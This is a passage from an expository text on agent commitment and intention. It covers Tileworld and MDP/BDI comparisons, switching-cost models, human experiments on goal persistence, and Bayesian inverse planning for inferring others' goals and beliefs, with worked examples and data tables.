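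Schut and Wooldridge also tested an adaptive agent that decided when to reconsider. It divided its average distance from all the cells on the grid by the estimated number of holes that had appeared since it last deliberated, and kept going if its target was closer than the result. With an average distance of 10 and two new holes, for example, it would continue to a hole three steps away but reconsider one eight steps away. This agent beat both others when planning took no time. When planning took four steps, it scored about as well as the bold agent with far fewer moves. However, the researchers had given it the world's rate of change, and its rule ignored how close the new holes were.

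The adaptive agent became less committed as the world changed faster. It also became less committed as planning became slower, although slow planning seems a reason to plan less often. Schut and Wooldridge's explanation is that the world changes more while the agent is planning, so the new plan goes out of date sooner.

In *Filtering as a Reasoning-Control Strategy*, Pollack tested a richer Tileworld in which the agent also had to refuel and build stockpiles. She combined 14 levels of commitment with 11 rates of change and ran 51 trials of each combination. The most committed agent scored higher on average than the least committed one at every rate, though the difference was statistically clear only at rates from 3 to 50, not at 1 or 60. The advantage first grew with the rate of change because the agent had more distractions to ignore and less time to think. It then shrank because good opportunities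 became so scarce that missing one mattered more.

Unlike Schut and Wooldridge, Pollack found no rate of change in the world at which constant reconsideration was better. Planning took time in her experiments but not in the world that produced their result. Her most committed agent also reconsidered occasionally, so it could still take an exceptional opportunity.

### Small worlds and large ones

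These experiments compare agents with each other but don't show how far any of them falls short of the best possible behaviour. An exact MDP solution would show this, but it soon becomes too large to compute. On an $n \times n$ grid, the agent can be in any of $n^2$ cells, and each cell may or may not contain a hole, so the number of states is

$$n^2 \times 2^{n^2}.$$

A 3 × 3 grid has 4,608 states, a 4 × 4 grid has about a million, and a 7 × 7 grid has about $10^{16}$. In *On Approximating the Best Decision for an Autonomous Agent*, Simari and Parsons put the practical limit for an exact solution at 4 × 4, or perhaps 5 × 5.

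For larger grids they used approximations. One tracked only the nearest hole, or the nearest two or three. Another joined four overlapping 4 × 4 solutions into a 7 × 7 window that moved with the agent. On a 7 × 7 grid, the best approximation beat the BDI agent even when the BDI agent's planning took no time. On a 20 × 20 grid, the BDI agent did much better in slowly changing worlds and never did worse.

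This is partly because the BDI agent could see the whole grid, while the MDP agent with the moving window could see only three cells in each direction. Simari and Parsons had to restrict its view because every extra cell doubles the number of possible arrangements of holes. Their approximations were crude, as they acknowledged, and reinforcement learners with neural networks can now handle far larger problems. The result therefore does not set a fixed problem size beyond which BDI agents win.

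### From intentions to policies and back

Simari and Parsons (2006), in *On the relationship between MDPs and the BDI architecture*, then asked how different the two kinds of agent really are. They define an intention as a state the agent has committed to reaching, and pair it with a plan, a fixed sequence of actions. The two models share states, actions and transition probabilities. Rewards serve only to produce a policy and desires only to produce an intention, so they set both aside and relate policies directly to intentions.

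To get an intention from a policy, they follow the policy from the current state, assuming each action has its most likely result, until they reach a state whose value is a local maximum. That state is the intention, and the actions leading to it form the plan. On the line, the optimal policy from cell 3 gives the plan "left, left" and the intention of being at A.

They also proved that a BDI agent's plans will match an optimal policy if the agent always chooses the best intention and the best plan for it, and breaks ties as the policy does. The first condition is hard to meet because a BDI agent normally chooses its intention before working out how to achieve it. Suppose the agent is in cell 5, and the reward is 1.1 at A and 1 at B. If the agent judges by reward alone, it will choose A. But A is worth only 0.80 from cell 5 because it is four steps away, while B is two steps away and worth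 0.9.

Simari and Parsons turn a plan into a policy by assigning values that rise along the planned path. For the plan "left, left, left" from cell 4, stepping left is worth 1 in cell 4, 2 in cell 3 and 3 in cell 2. A standard algorithm then spreads these values, with a discount, to the remaining cells, so an agent blown by the wind to cell 5 heads back to the path and on to A.

Simari and Parsons also describe these numbers as a reward function. If the agent collected them on every visit, it would have the same problem as the marathon runner. Starting from cell 2, stepping back and forth between cells 2 and 3 and earning 2 on each step left is worth about 9.5, compared with 3 for entering A.

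Even with fixed values, the new policy takes the agent to A only because it contains nothing about B. Simari and Parsons call it a snapshot, which may no longer be valid once the agent changes its intention. They suggest building a complete policy by working out which intention the agent would adopt in every state, although this would take at least as much computation as solving the MDP. But if the state is only the agent's position, the intention in such a policy depends only on where the agent is. In cell 5, an agent that set out for A should go left and one that set out for B should go right, but a policy based on position alone can't make both do so.

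### Charging the agent for a change of goal

The remedy is to include the goal in the state, just as a reward machine includes whether the agent has its cup. The agent is now in a state such as "cell 5, heading for A". At each step it can keep its goal or switch to the other one, and switching costs it an amount $c$. Let $V_A(s)$ and $V_B(s)$ be the values of going to A and to B from cell $s$. An agent heading for A switches if

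$$V_B(s) - V_A(s) > c.$$

This has the same form as the points rule in Tileworld, but it compares values instead of points and changes the goal rather than just making the agent reconsider it.

Suppose that the agent is heading for A when a strong gust pushes it to the right.

| Cell | Value of A | Value of B | Gain from switching to B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.729 | 0.9 | 0.171 |
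| 6 | 0.656 | 1 | 0.344 |

In cell 5, a plain reward maximiser turns back and goes to B. An agent with a switching penalty above 0.171 continues to A. With a penalty of 0.2, for example, switching is worth $0.9 - 0.2 = 0.7$, less than the 0.729 for keeping A. If the gust pushes this agent to cell 6, switching is worth 0.8 after the penalty and keeping A is worth only 0.656, so it goes to B. The penalty sets how much value the agent will give up to keep its goal.

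The same charge stops the agent from going back and forth when rewards change. In the earlier example, the agent in cell 3 turned back when the reward at B rose to 1.5, because going to B was worth about 0.10 more than going on to A. With a charge of 0.2, the agent keeps going and reaches A two steps later. If the reward at B had risen to 2, the gain would have been about 0.47, which is more than the charge, so the agent would still have turned back.

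A switching cost can also keep an agent pursuing an impossible goal. Suppose that A closes while the agent is in cell 3 and that B gives a reward of only 0.2. Going to B is worth about 0.15, less than the switching cost, so the agent keeps a goal it knows it cannot reach. Cohen and Levesque's agent would drop it. A modeller can combine the two approaches by waiving the switching cost when the agent believes its goal is impossible or no longer has a reason to pursue it. It is still unclear whether the switching cost is anything more than another desire.

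### When persistence pays

Some switching costs are real. The traveller to New York loses money if she cancels her hotel, and it is reasonable for an agent to take such losses into account. If the switching cost is only a number that the designer has added, it needs another justification, such as saving time.

Suppose that the agent in cell 5 doesn't know whether B is open and would need one step to work it out. Let $p$ be the probability that B is open. Going straight on to A is worth 0.729. If the agent stops to think, it will go to B if B is open and to A otherwise, so stopping is worth

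$$0.9 \times \bigl(0.9p + 0.729(1-p)\bigr) = 0.656 + 0.154p.$$

This is more than 0.729 only if $p$ is above about 0.47. If thinking takes two steps, it can never help, because B is only two steps closer than A. An agent that thought for one step before every move would take six steps to get from cell 4 to A, which would reduce the value of the trip from 0.81 to 0.59.

An agent that knows how its world works and can think instantly doesn't need an artificial switching cost. If rewards tend to rise and fall, the modeller can include those changes in the transition probabilities, and an agent following the optimal policy will ignore news that is likely to be out of date before it can be used. Rules for persistence are useful to agents that can't compute such a policy or don't know the probabilities.

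In the original example, the agent in cell 5 already knows that A is worth 0.729 and B is worth 0.9. It has no more thinking to do, nothing to cancel and no reason to expect the rewards to change. If it still goes to A, it can fairly be called "stubborn", because it gives up 0.171 and gains nothing.

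## Testing models of commitment against people

Most people are stubborn in this way when a game puts them in the position of the agent in cell 5. In *Intention beyond desire*, Cheng, Zhao and colleagues (2023) had people steer a hungry agent across a 15-by-15 grid to either of two equally good restaurants. They asked players to reach one in as few steps as possible and promised a bonus for doing so. The instructions didn't mention intentions or commitment, so a player who clung to one restaurant did so unprompted and made her result worse.

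### Pushed off course

In the first experiment, 50 students played ten rounds. Both restaurants were equally far from the start, between 8 and 12 steps away. At each step the agent had a 10 per cent chance of drifting into a neighbouring cell instead of the one the player had chosen, and the players knew this. The drifts were random in the first nine rounds. In the tenth, the program waited for the first step that would take the agent towards one restaurant and away from the other, then moved it one cell in the opposite direction instead. The restaurant the player had tried to approach was now two steps further away than the other, as A is from cell 5. None of the players noticed anything unusual about the last round.

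Thirty-five of the 50 players still went to their original restaurant, while none of 50 simulated reward maximisers did. The random drifts occasionally had similar effects. When a random drift left the restaurants equally far away, players kept to the original in 30 of 41 cases and the simulated agents in 26 of 52. When a random drift left the original further away, players kept to it in 12 of 14 cases and the simulated agents in none of 10.

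Players who took longer to reveal a destination were more likely to end up there, and the odds rose by about 22 per cent for each extra step. Cheng and colleagues suggest that longer deliberation produces a firmer commitment. But players who revealed their destination late also had fewer steps left in which random drift could change it, and nobody controlled how long they waited.

### Why random mistakes cannot explain it

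People make mistakes, so the simulated agents had to make some too. Cheng, Zhao and colleagues, in *Intentional Commitment as Goal Perseverance in Human Planning*, describe the settings. The agent received 30 for reaching either restaurant and lost 1/30 with each step, and the discount factor was 0.9. It chose actions at random, with better ones more likely:

$$p(a \mid s) \propto \exp\bigl(\beta\, Q^*(s,a)\bigr).$$

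At $\beta = 0$ every action is equally likely, and as $\beta$ grows the agent comes closer to always choosing the best one. Cheng and colleagues used 2.5, a value from earlier studies of human navigation. The ratio between the probabilities of two actions is

$$\frac{p(a_1 \mid s)}{p(a_2 \mid s)} = \exp\bigl(\beta\,(Q^*(s,a_1) - Q^*(s,a_2))\bigr).$$

If the two actions are worth the same, the ratio is 1 whatever $\beta$ is. Extra noise makes the agent wander more, but can't make it favour the restaurant it was heading for.

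When the original restaurant has become worse, noise can make an agent appear slightly persistent. On the line, stepping left in cell 5 is worth 0.729 and stepping right is worth 0.9. With $\beta = 2.5$, the agent steps left 39 per cent of the time. Lowering $\beta$ brings this closer to 50 per cent but never above it, whereas 70 per cent of the players persisted. With rewards of 30 instead of 1, an agent with the same $\beta$ almost never takes the wrong step, so none of the simulated agents persisted.

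The noisy agent's state is only its position, so it has no record of where it was going. A model of the players needs to include that record.

### Closing off an alternative

An agent could keep such a record and still have no reason to avoid temptation. Ulysses wanted to hear the Sirens and still get home, so he told his crew to tie him to the mast. In their second experiment, Cheng and colleagues tested whether people do something similar in an ordinary game. They added barriers that formed crossroads with two equally good paths. The first led efficiently to only one restaurant, while the second could still lead to either. A reward maximiser has no reason to prefer either path, and a player who has already chosen a restaurant has no obvious reason to prefer the first, since the second gets her there just as quickly.

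Twenty students each played 240 rounds in which they reached a crossroads after 0, 1, 2, 4 or 6 steps. When the crossroads came at the start or after one step, players took the closed path 43 or 44 per cent of the time, not reliably different from half. The figure was 65 per cent after two steps, 86 per cent after four and 80 per cent after six. The simulated agents showed no preference at any distance, a useful check because barriers and random drifts can make one path slightly better in ways that are hard to see.

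The final round again contained a planned push, but this one left the restaurants equally far away. Nineteen of the 20 players resumed the trip to their original restaurant, compared with 11 of 20 simulated agents.

People might have chosen the closed path because they liked something about its shape. To test this, the researchers ran a preregistered replication with 61 people online. For about half of them, the researchers kept the barriers the same but moved both restaurants slightly, so that both paths were open. These players took the formerly closed path 48 per cent of the time after four steps. Players with the original layout took it 64 per cent of the time, which confirmed the preference, though the students had taken it far more often, at 86 per cent.

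In the replication, people also tended to avoid the closed path when they had no time to choose a restaurant first. Only 34 per cent took that path when the crossroads came at the very start, compared with 45 per cent in the altered layout. Players seem to keep their options open until they have chosen a restaurant, and then give up the alternatives.

### Settling the next destination early

To test whether people form partial plans of the kind Bratman described, Cheng and colleagues had 20 students play a game like *Pac-Man*, in which an agent eats dots on a grid. There were always two dots. When the agent ate one, the other stayed in place and a new one appeared. A player who had already chosen the remaining dot as her next target should favour it over the new one, but a reward maximiser should go to whichever is closer.

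When the dots were equally far away, players went to the old one about 60 per cent of the time. They also set off towards it sooner, after 353 milliseconds compared with 405 for the new dot. The simulated agents had no preference. But the old dot had been on the screen longer, so players may have started sooner simply because they had already seen where it was.

Players had only a weak preference for the old dot. They chose it in 17 per cent of rounds when it was five steps further away than the new one, and they chose the new dot in 4 per cent of rounds when it was five steps further away. In a statistical model of these choices, each extra step lowered the log-odds of choosing a dot by 0.56, and being the old dot raised them by 0.47, so the preference made up for roughly 0.84 of a step ($0.47/0.56$). In the first experiment, by contrast, most players accepted two extra steps to reach a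 restaurant they had begun to approach.

### Five-year-olds and six-year-olds

Zhai, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *The development of commitment*, gave a shorter version of the dot game to 25 five-year-olds and 25 six-year-olds in Hangzhou, China. The children earned stickers for completing blocks of rounds. Nobody told them to choose a dot in advance or stay with it. The distances balanced out over the whole game, so a child without a bias would choose the old dot half the time.

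| Group | Chose the old dot, all rounds | Chose the old dot, equal distances |
|---|---|---|
| Five-year-olds | 44.2% | 41.6% |
| Six-year-olds | 56.6% | 58.4% |
| Adults | 56.5% | 59.8% |

The six-year-olds behaved like the adults. The five-year-olds favoured the new dot, although this preference only just reached statistical significance across all rounds (p = 0.046). The difference between the two age groups was clearer (p = 0.007).

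Zhai and colleagues thought that young children might fail to commit because new things capture their attention. They gave the same children a second task, in which the children saw a picture of a dog or a duck, then a picture of a cat or a frog. They had to press one key if a cat followed a dog, and another key for any other pair. Children who keep the first picture in mind can prepare their response, an ability known as proactive control. Children with better proactive control chose the old dot more often (r = 0.40), and the correlation remained after controlling for age (r = 0.32).

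This is a correlation, so it doesn't prove that proactive control makes commitment possible. The result also concerns a goal that the child has not yet started to pursue. Cheng and colleagues describe an experiment by Chu and Schulz in which children aged four to six chose between helping a hungry kitten and a lost one, and tended to stick with their choice even after it became the harder option. Younger children may therefore be able to persist with a goal they have explicitly chosen, but not yet be able to plan the next one while pursuing the first.

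### Playing beside other people

*Spontaneous coordination with self-commitment* (Cheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) repeated the first restaurant experiment in four settings, with 50 people in each. The first group played alone in a private room. The second saw another player on the screen and believed it was a person in the next room, but it was a reward maximiser that ignored them. The third played beside a real person. The fourth played alone while someone sat behind them reading a book. For those with another player, the instructions said that the two tasks were independent and that both players could go to the same restaurant.

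| Setting | Kept to the original restaurant after the planned push | Average extra steps in the other rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 56% | 0.51 |
| Beside an artificial player | 88% | 1.67 |
| Beside another person | 92% | 1.00 |
| With someone reading in the room | 86% | 0.53 |

Each kind of company made people more persistent, even the reader, who had been told not to watch. Company probably did not just make people more alert, since alertness should have helped them find the shorter route. The size of the effect depends on the rate of persistence among people who were alone. In the earlier paper on perseverance, Cheng and colleagues compared similar figures for company with the 70 per cent who had persisted alone, and the difference was only borderline for people with an observer (p = 0.054). The contrast looks much larger in the later study because only 56 per cent persisted alone.

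The presence of another player also affected which restaurant people chose. People went to a different restaurant from the artificial player in 70 per cent of rounds, and pairs of people went to different restaurants in 66 per cent. When the artificial player showed its destination first, people went elsewhere 71 per cent of the time. When the person did so first, the two went to different restaurants 55 per cent of the time, which is not reliably different from half, but this happened in only 29 rounds. Cheng and colleagues suggest that people treat the first player to head for a restaurant as having a claim to it. This can outweigh a commitment. When both players revealed a destination at the same moment, people stayed with their first choice 77 per cent of the time, compared with 97 per cent in the other rounds.

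People revealed their destinations later when another player was on the screen, according to a model that estimates a player's destination after each move. The delay was tiny with the artificial player (d = 0.004) but moderate with a real person (d = 0.48), probably because the two people were waiting for each other. The person reading a book had no detectable effect on timing, so another person's presence can strengthen a commitment without changing when people make it.

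### Sunk costs and progress

People often continue with a failing project because of what they have already put into it. *Goal commitment is supported by vmPFC through selective attention* (Holton, Grohn and colleagues, 2024) studied this with a fishing game. Thirty people gradually filled a net with crab, octopus or fish, and earned a reward only when it was full. The net held only one kind at a time, so switching meant losing the catch.

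Staying with a poor catch can be sensible if the net is nearly full. To account for this, Holton and colleagues compared people with a model that simulated future offers and chose whichever kind would fill the net fastest. People stayed with their current catch longer than the model did, and this bias grew as the net filled. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026) repeated the game with language models. Most of them differed from people, and GPT-5 was more persistent.

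*Building momentum* (Aenugu and O’Doherty, 2025) used a card game in which players collected sets of seven matching tokens and could switch between sets without losing any. Suppose a player has five hats and no cats, and each attempt now has a 0.2 chance of producing a hat or a 0.8 chance of producing a cat. Finishing the hats would take $2/0.2 = 10$ rounds on average and the cats $7/0.8 = 8.75$, so she should switch to cats. With six hats she should stay with hats, because the last one would take only five rounds on average.

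Players favoured the fuller set more than a forward-looking model did, so fear of losing their progress can't be the whole explanation. Aenugu and O'Doherty propose that progress gives a goal momentum, meaning that each success adds to the goal's value and the added value carries over into later rounds even after progress has slowed.

Neither lost progress nor momentum explains the restaurant results well. Until a player reveals her destination, each useful step brings her equally close to both restaurants. The planned push then leaves her closer to the other one, so an agent that judged goals by progress would switch. In the dot game, the player has just walked to a different dot and has made no deliberate progress towards the old one. Sunk costs could still play a part if people count all their earlier steps towards the restaurant they eventually choose. That would fit the finding that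 players who revealed their destinations late persisted more.

### Saving thought

Bratman argued that commitment spares an agent repeated deliberation. Another explanation, then, is that players may stay with a restaurant because making a new plan takes effort. If so, they should persist less when they have more time to plan. Cheng and colleagues tested this by pausing the game for two or five seconds after every drift. Persistence fell from 70 per cent to 30 per cent with either pause.

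These were early results from 20 people in each group, so the 30 per cent figure is a rough estimate. The pause may also have given players time to stop themselves from repeating a keypress, as well as time to plan. In the original game, a player might have pressed the same key again before noticing the push, which would have put her back at an equal distance from both restaurants.

Saving thought probably explains some but not all of the persistence. The people who persisted after a pause had plenty of time to see, on an open grid, that the other restaurant was closer. They were probably not just careless either, because people playing alone in the later study went to a worse restaurant in only 1.8 per cent of rounds with random drifts.

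The choices at the crossroads are harder to explain this way. The closed path might save thought later by leaving only one restaurant to consider. But Cheng and colleagues point out that a player first has to work out which path is closed, and it would be easier to pick one at random. The saving also can't explain why people preferred the open path at the start.

People may avoid reconsidering a goal by focusing their attention on it. Before each choice in a second session of the fishing game, Holton and colleagues briefly showed symbols for the three kinds of seafood and asked people where each had been. People were faster and more accurate with the kind they were collecting, although answering well had no effect on their catch. Those whose accuracy was more skewed toward that kind also persisted more (r = 0.50). As the net filled, attractive alternatives lost more of their influence on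 people's choices than bad news about the current catch did.

In a separate group of 26 patients with brain lesions, damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex reduced commitment and improved performance. People would have done better with less commitment, at least in this game. Commitment could still help when there are more distractions or planning is harder.

### What options and switching costs predict

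The models of commitment from earlier sections make different predictions for the restaurant games. The table leaves out random mistakes.

| Model | Original restaurant now two steps further | Restaurants equally far again | Crossroads after four steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward maximiser | Never persists | Persists half the time | No preference |
| Interruptible option | Never persists | Always persists | No preference |
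| Option that must finish | Always persists | Always persists | No preference |
| Switching cost worth more than two steps | Always persists | Always persists | No preference |
| People playing alone | 56–70% persist | 95% persist | 64–86% take the closed path |

The results rule out a pure reward maximiser. They also rule out an interruptible option as a general model, because it drops a restaurant as soon as the other is closer. A hierarchical model whose manager picks a restaurant and lets the worker finish the trip predicts more persistence than people showed. A switching cost can produce the observed mixture of persistence and switching if it is more than two steps for some people and less for others.

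*When AI Agents Should Repair, Replan, or Abandon* (2026) describes the same effect in theory, where an agent that faces a penalty for revising its plans keeps carrying out plans it would not choose if it were starting afresh. In 25 simulated settings, raising the penalty never narrowed the range of conditions in which this happened.

However, one fixed switching cost does not fit all the experiments. The cost has to exceed two steps for most players in the first restaurant game, but the old dot's advantage in the dot game was worth less than one step. Zhai and colleagues add that a cost of physically changing direction can't explain the dot game, because the new dot appears before the player has moved towards the old one. A cost of changing plans could explain it, but only if the player had already chosen the old dot. A hierarchical model also needs this advance choice, so its manager has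 to pick the next goal while the worker is still pursuing the current one.

The penalty for abandoning a goal would also have to be larger when another person is present. A modeller can build this in, but the penalty then describes people's persistence without explaining it.

Neither model predicts the preference for the closed path. An agent already committed to a restaurant can reach it equally quickly by both paths, and a switching cost doesn't make the alternative worse. An undecided agent that anticipates a switching cost might have a reason to put off choosing, which could help explain why people took the open path at the start. To explain why they later took the closed one, a model needs to make the alternative itself undesirable, for example by including the effort of resisting it.

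### Making oneself predictable

*Intentional commitment through an internalized theory of mind* (Cheng, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) proposes that people prefer the closed path because it makes their destination obvious. Being predictable helps people work together, as when hunters must all chase the same animal. People may have become so used to being predictable that they act as if watched even when alone.

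Their model starts as an ordinary reward maximiser. An imagined observer watches its moves and estimates the probability that it is going to each restaurant. Once the two probabilities differ by more than 0.08, the agent adopts one of the restaurants as its goal, usually the one the observer thinks more likely. From then on it ignores the reward for the other restaurant, and receives a bonus for moves that reveal its goal $g$:

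$$r = r_{\text{goal}} + \alpha\,\frac{P(s' \mid s, g)}{\sum_{g'} P(s' \mid s, g')}.$$

The fraction is the probability that the agent enters state $s'$ if its goal is $g$, divided by the sum of that probability over all possible goals. Suppose that at a crossroads an agent going to A is equally likely to take the closed path or the open one, while an agent going to B always takes the open path. For an agent going to A, the fraction is $0.5/(0.5+0) = 1$ on the closed path and $0.5/(0.5+1) \approx 0.33$ on the open one. Cheng and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 5.5, so the bonus is 5.5 for the closed path and about 1.8 for the open one.

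The model closely matched how people's preference for the closed path changed with distance (r = 0.98), but the researchers had adjusted both $\alpha$ and the threshold of 0.08 to fit just five averages. With the same settings, the model also resumed its original trip 90 per cent of the time after a push that left the restaurants equally far away, which is a better test. The model does not explain why people preferred the open path at the start, because it is indifferent between the two paths until it adopts a goal.

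Cheng and colleagues also asked 60 people to watch recorded trips and guess the destination. Midway through, the observers gave the true destination an average probability of 0.73 when a person had made the trip, 0.75 when the model had, and 0.66 when a reward maximiser had. The players' destinations were therefore easier to guess than the reward maximiser's, but this doesn't show that the players were trying to reveal them, because anyone who decides early and avoids distractions will also be easier to predict.

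The experiments with another person present give the theory mixed support. It correctly predicts that people persist more when someone else is in the room. But if people mainly wanted to be predictable, they should also have revealed their destinations sooner when another player could see them, and instead they revealed them later. Cheng and colleagues think people first avoid showing a commitment while they work out what the other player will do, and then keep to the one they make. The 2022 model does not include this waiting period.

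The crossroads can't distinguish a wish to be understood from a wish to avoid temptation, because the closed path serves both. A clearer test would offer a path that reveals the player's destination but leaves the other restaurant just as easy to reach. A player who wants to be understood should take it, but one who only wants to avoid temptation would have no reason to.

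## Inferring another agent's goal from its actions

Observers who watched half of a recorded restaurant trip, only a few steps on a grid, could often tell where the player was going. Psychologists regard such guesses as part of theory of mind, the ability to attribute beliefs, desires and intentions to others and use these to predict their actions.

Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, describe a woman walking down the street who suddenly pauses, turns and runs back the way she came. She may be an erratic walker, she may have changed her mind about where to go, or she may have finished an errand, such as posting a letter, and be hurrying to the next one. Her movements fit all three explanations, so an observer needs further assumptions to choose between them.

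### Running a planner backwards

The main assumption is that agents act more or less rationally. The philosopher Daniel Dennett held that we expect an agent to choose the actions that achieve its desires most efficiently, given its beliefs. Inverse planning turns this expectation into a calculation. The observer starts with a prior $P(g)$, the probability of each possible goal $g$ before the agent moves. A planner then works out how likely the observed actions would be if the agent had that goal, and Bayes' rule combines the two:

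$$P(g \mid \text{actions}) \propto P(\text{actions} \mid g)\,P(g).$$

The planner usually solves an MDP for each goal. To allow for mistakes, it gives each action a probability proportional to $\exp(\beta Q)$, a rule called softmax that Cheng and colleagues' simulated players also follow. The inverse temperature $\beta$ is higher for an agent that makes fewer mistakes.

Suppose an observer watches the agent on the line start from cell 4, and thinks it equally likely to want café A or café B, but not both. If the goal is B, stepping right is worth 0.81 and stepping left 0.656. With $\beta = 10$, the agent steps right with probability

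$$\frac{e^{8.1}}{e^{8.1}+e^{6.56}} \approx 0.82.$$

If the goal is A, the values are swapped and the probability of a step to the right is 0.18. The priors are equal, so after one step to the right the probability of goal B is $0.82/(0.82+0.18) = 0.82$. The same calculation applies to the next step, with the new probabilities as priors.

| Step | Probability if the goal is A | Probability if the goal is B | Probability of goal B afterwards |
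|---|---|---|---|
| Cell 4 to cell 5 | 0.18 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Cell 5 to cell 6 | 0.20 | 0.85 | 0.95 |

These answers depend on how rational the observer assumes the agent is. With $\beta = 2.5$, the same two steps raise the probability of B to only 0.60 and then 0.68. With $\beta = 0$, the observer assumes the agent moves at random and learns nothing from its steps. With $\beta = 50$, the observer is more than 99.9 per cent sure of B after one step, so a single wrong step by an agent heading for A would convince the observer that its goal was B until the agent turned back.

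The observer's prior also affects the inference. With $\beta = 10$ again, an observer who knows that the agent goes to A nine days out of ten would give B a probability of 0.34 after one step and 0.69 after two.

### Goals that change along the way

Suppose the agent steps right into cell 5 and then back to cell 4, like the woman in the street. If its goal never changes, one of the two steps must have been a mistake. Stepping back would be a slightly worse mistake for an agent going to B than stepping right would be for an agent going to A, so A is slightly more probable, at 0.53.

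The agent may also have changed its goal. If the observer assumes that the agent picks its goal again with probability 0.25 after each step, older steps count for less and the probability of A rises to 0.64. If the observer assumes that the agent picks again after every step, only the latest step counts and the probability is 0.84.

Baker and colleagues compared these assumptions with people's judgements. In their first experiment, 16 people watched a dot, described as an intelligent alien, move through a maze with three marked goals. A wall stood in the way, sometimes with a gap in it. The animation paused partway, and people rated how likely each goal was. When the alien walked round a wall that had a gap, people rated the goal just behind the wall as unlikely, since an alien going there would have used the gap. They did not make this inference when the wall was solid.

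In a second experiment, 16 people saw a longer stretch of the path and judged which goal the alien had "in mind" at an earlier point. In a third, 23 people watched complete trips and predicted which of two routes the alien would take from a new starting place. The table gives the correlation between people's average judgements and each model's output.

| Model of the agent | Current goal | Goal at an earlier point | Route from a new start |
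|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
| Goal that can change | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| Fixed goal with a possible subgoal | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| Only the latest step counts | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

In the first experiment, the rule that uses only the latest step predicted people's ratings almost as well as the best model, because most paths pointed clearly to one goal. It failed on paths whose latest steps fitted two goals equally well. People were evidently using the whole path, because after the alien had gone round a wall with a gap, they rated goal A nearly twice as likely as goal B, while under the rule the two were about equally likely.

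No single model performed best in all three experiments, and the best-fitting $\beta$ ranged from 0.5 to 5. A modeller therefore has to decide what kinds of goal an observer will consider in each task. The instructions described the dots as intelligent aliens, so the experiments don't show how people decide whether a moving thing has a goal at all.

### Detours and subgoals

The third experiment favoured subgoals because the aliens repeatedly made detours through the same place. A single detour is weak evidence for a subgoal, because an observer can explain any path perfectly by inventing a subgoal for every bend. An observer using Bayes' rule therefore has to weigh the better fit against a lower prior for more complicated goals.

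Suppose the agent's cup is in cell 5 every morning, and the agent steps right from cell 4, then turns around and walks to A. The observer gives "fetch the cup, then go to A" a prior of 0.1 and "go to A" a prior of 0.9. With $\beta = 10$, the first step has a probability of 0.78 if the agent wants the cup and 0.18 if it doesn't. The remaining steps are equally likely either way. One trip raises the probability of the cup subgoal to 0.33, a second to 0.68 and a third to 0.90. People's confidence in a subgoal also grew over repeated trips, and grew more when the detour was longer.

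An agent may have different subgoals on different days. Nakahashi, Baker and Tenenbaum studied this in *Modeling Human Understanding of Complex Intentional Action with a Bayesian Nonparametric Subgoal Model* (2016), using a simulated warehouse where a worker collected items on the way to a delivery point. Each job had one or more lists of required items. Workers could also pick up extra items along their route, so collecting an item didn't prove that it was on a list. The 29 participants saw eight trips for each of 22 jobs and inferred the lists.

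The model divides a trip at the subgoals and assumes the agent moves approximately rationally within each part. It doesn't fix the number of subgoal lists in advance, but it gives new ones a low prior probability. If seven trips already share a list, the prior odds that the eighth belongs to it rather than to a new one are 7 to 0.015. The eighth trip therefore gets its own list only if a new list makes the trip about 470 times more likely.

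The model's predictions correlated with people's answers at 0.973, compared with 0.644 for a version that treated every trip separately. Two simpler rules did worse. Assuming that the worker needed every item collected gave a correlation of 0.495, and counting how often each possible list appeared among the collected items gave 0.267. In one job, every trip passed through item 5 and also picked up other items. People and the full model both inferred that only item 5 was required, because the worker went out of the way to reach it. Nakahashi and colleagues also simulated a helper that fetched items for the worker. The helper learned the lists from fewer trips and recognised the worker's goal sooner when it used this model than when it used the alternatives.

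Some desires leave the order of the subgoals open. *Interpreting actions by attributing compositional desires* (Velez-Ginorio, Siegel and colleagues, 2017) builds complex desires out of simple ones. For example, a person might want either coffee and milk or tea, and then a scone. She could get the coffee first, get the milk first, or have tea instead. Each of these is a different intention, and an observer who sees her carry out one has to work out that the others would also have satisfied her. If the café runs out of milk, an observer who has inferred only "coffee, milk, scone" will expect her to give up, while one who has inferred the whole desire will expect her to order tea.

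### Agents who may be mistaken

The maze models assume that the agent knows where everything is. Davidson's traveller is going to London, Ontario by mistake, and an observer who made the same assumption about him would conclude that he wanted to go there.

Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2017), in *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing*, tested whether people infer beliefs and desires together. In their main example, a student leaves his office to buy lunch. Korean, Lebanese and Mexican food trucks sometimes come to campus, but there are only two parking spots. He can see the Korean truck in the near spot. He walks past it and round a building until he can see the far spot, finds the Lebanese truck there, and goes back to the Korean one. Although the Mexican truck wasn't on campus, people concluded that it was the one he wanted most and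 that he had expected to find it in the far spot.

The model uses a partially observable MDP, in which the agent acts on beliefs about the state because it can't see all of it. Let $s$ be the actual situation, $o$ what the agent sees, $b_0$ and $b_1$ its beliefs before and after looking, $d$ its desires and $a$ its next action. Then

$$P(b_0,b_1,d,o,s \mid a) \propto P(a \mid b_1,d)\,P(b_1 \mid o,b_0)\,P(o \mid s)\,P(b_0,d,s).$$

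The observer starts with a prior, works out what the agent can see from its position and how that would change its beliefs, and then estimates how likely the action would be given those beliefs and the agent's desires. When the student walks past the Korean truck, the observer has to raise the probability that he both prefers some other truck and thinks it may be round the corner.

In the first experiment, 16 people rated the student's desires and his initial belief about the far spot. In the second, people couldn't see three food carts and had to infer their positions from how someone searched for lunch. The table shows how strongly the full model and three alternatives correlated with people's judgements.

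| Model | Desires | Beliefs | Positions of hidden carts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| Agent knows everything | 0.72 | −0.02 | 0.63 |
| Walking costs nothing | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.46 |
| Rule based on direction of movement | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.61 |

A model that assumes the agent knows everything can't represent a false belief, so it was bound to fail at inferring beliefs. The more informative result is that it also did worse at inferring desires, since an observer who misjudges what the agent believes will misjudge what it wants.

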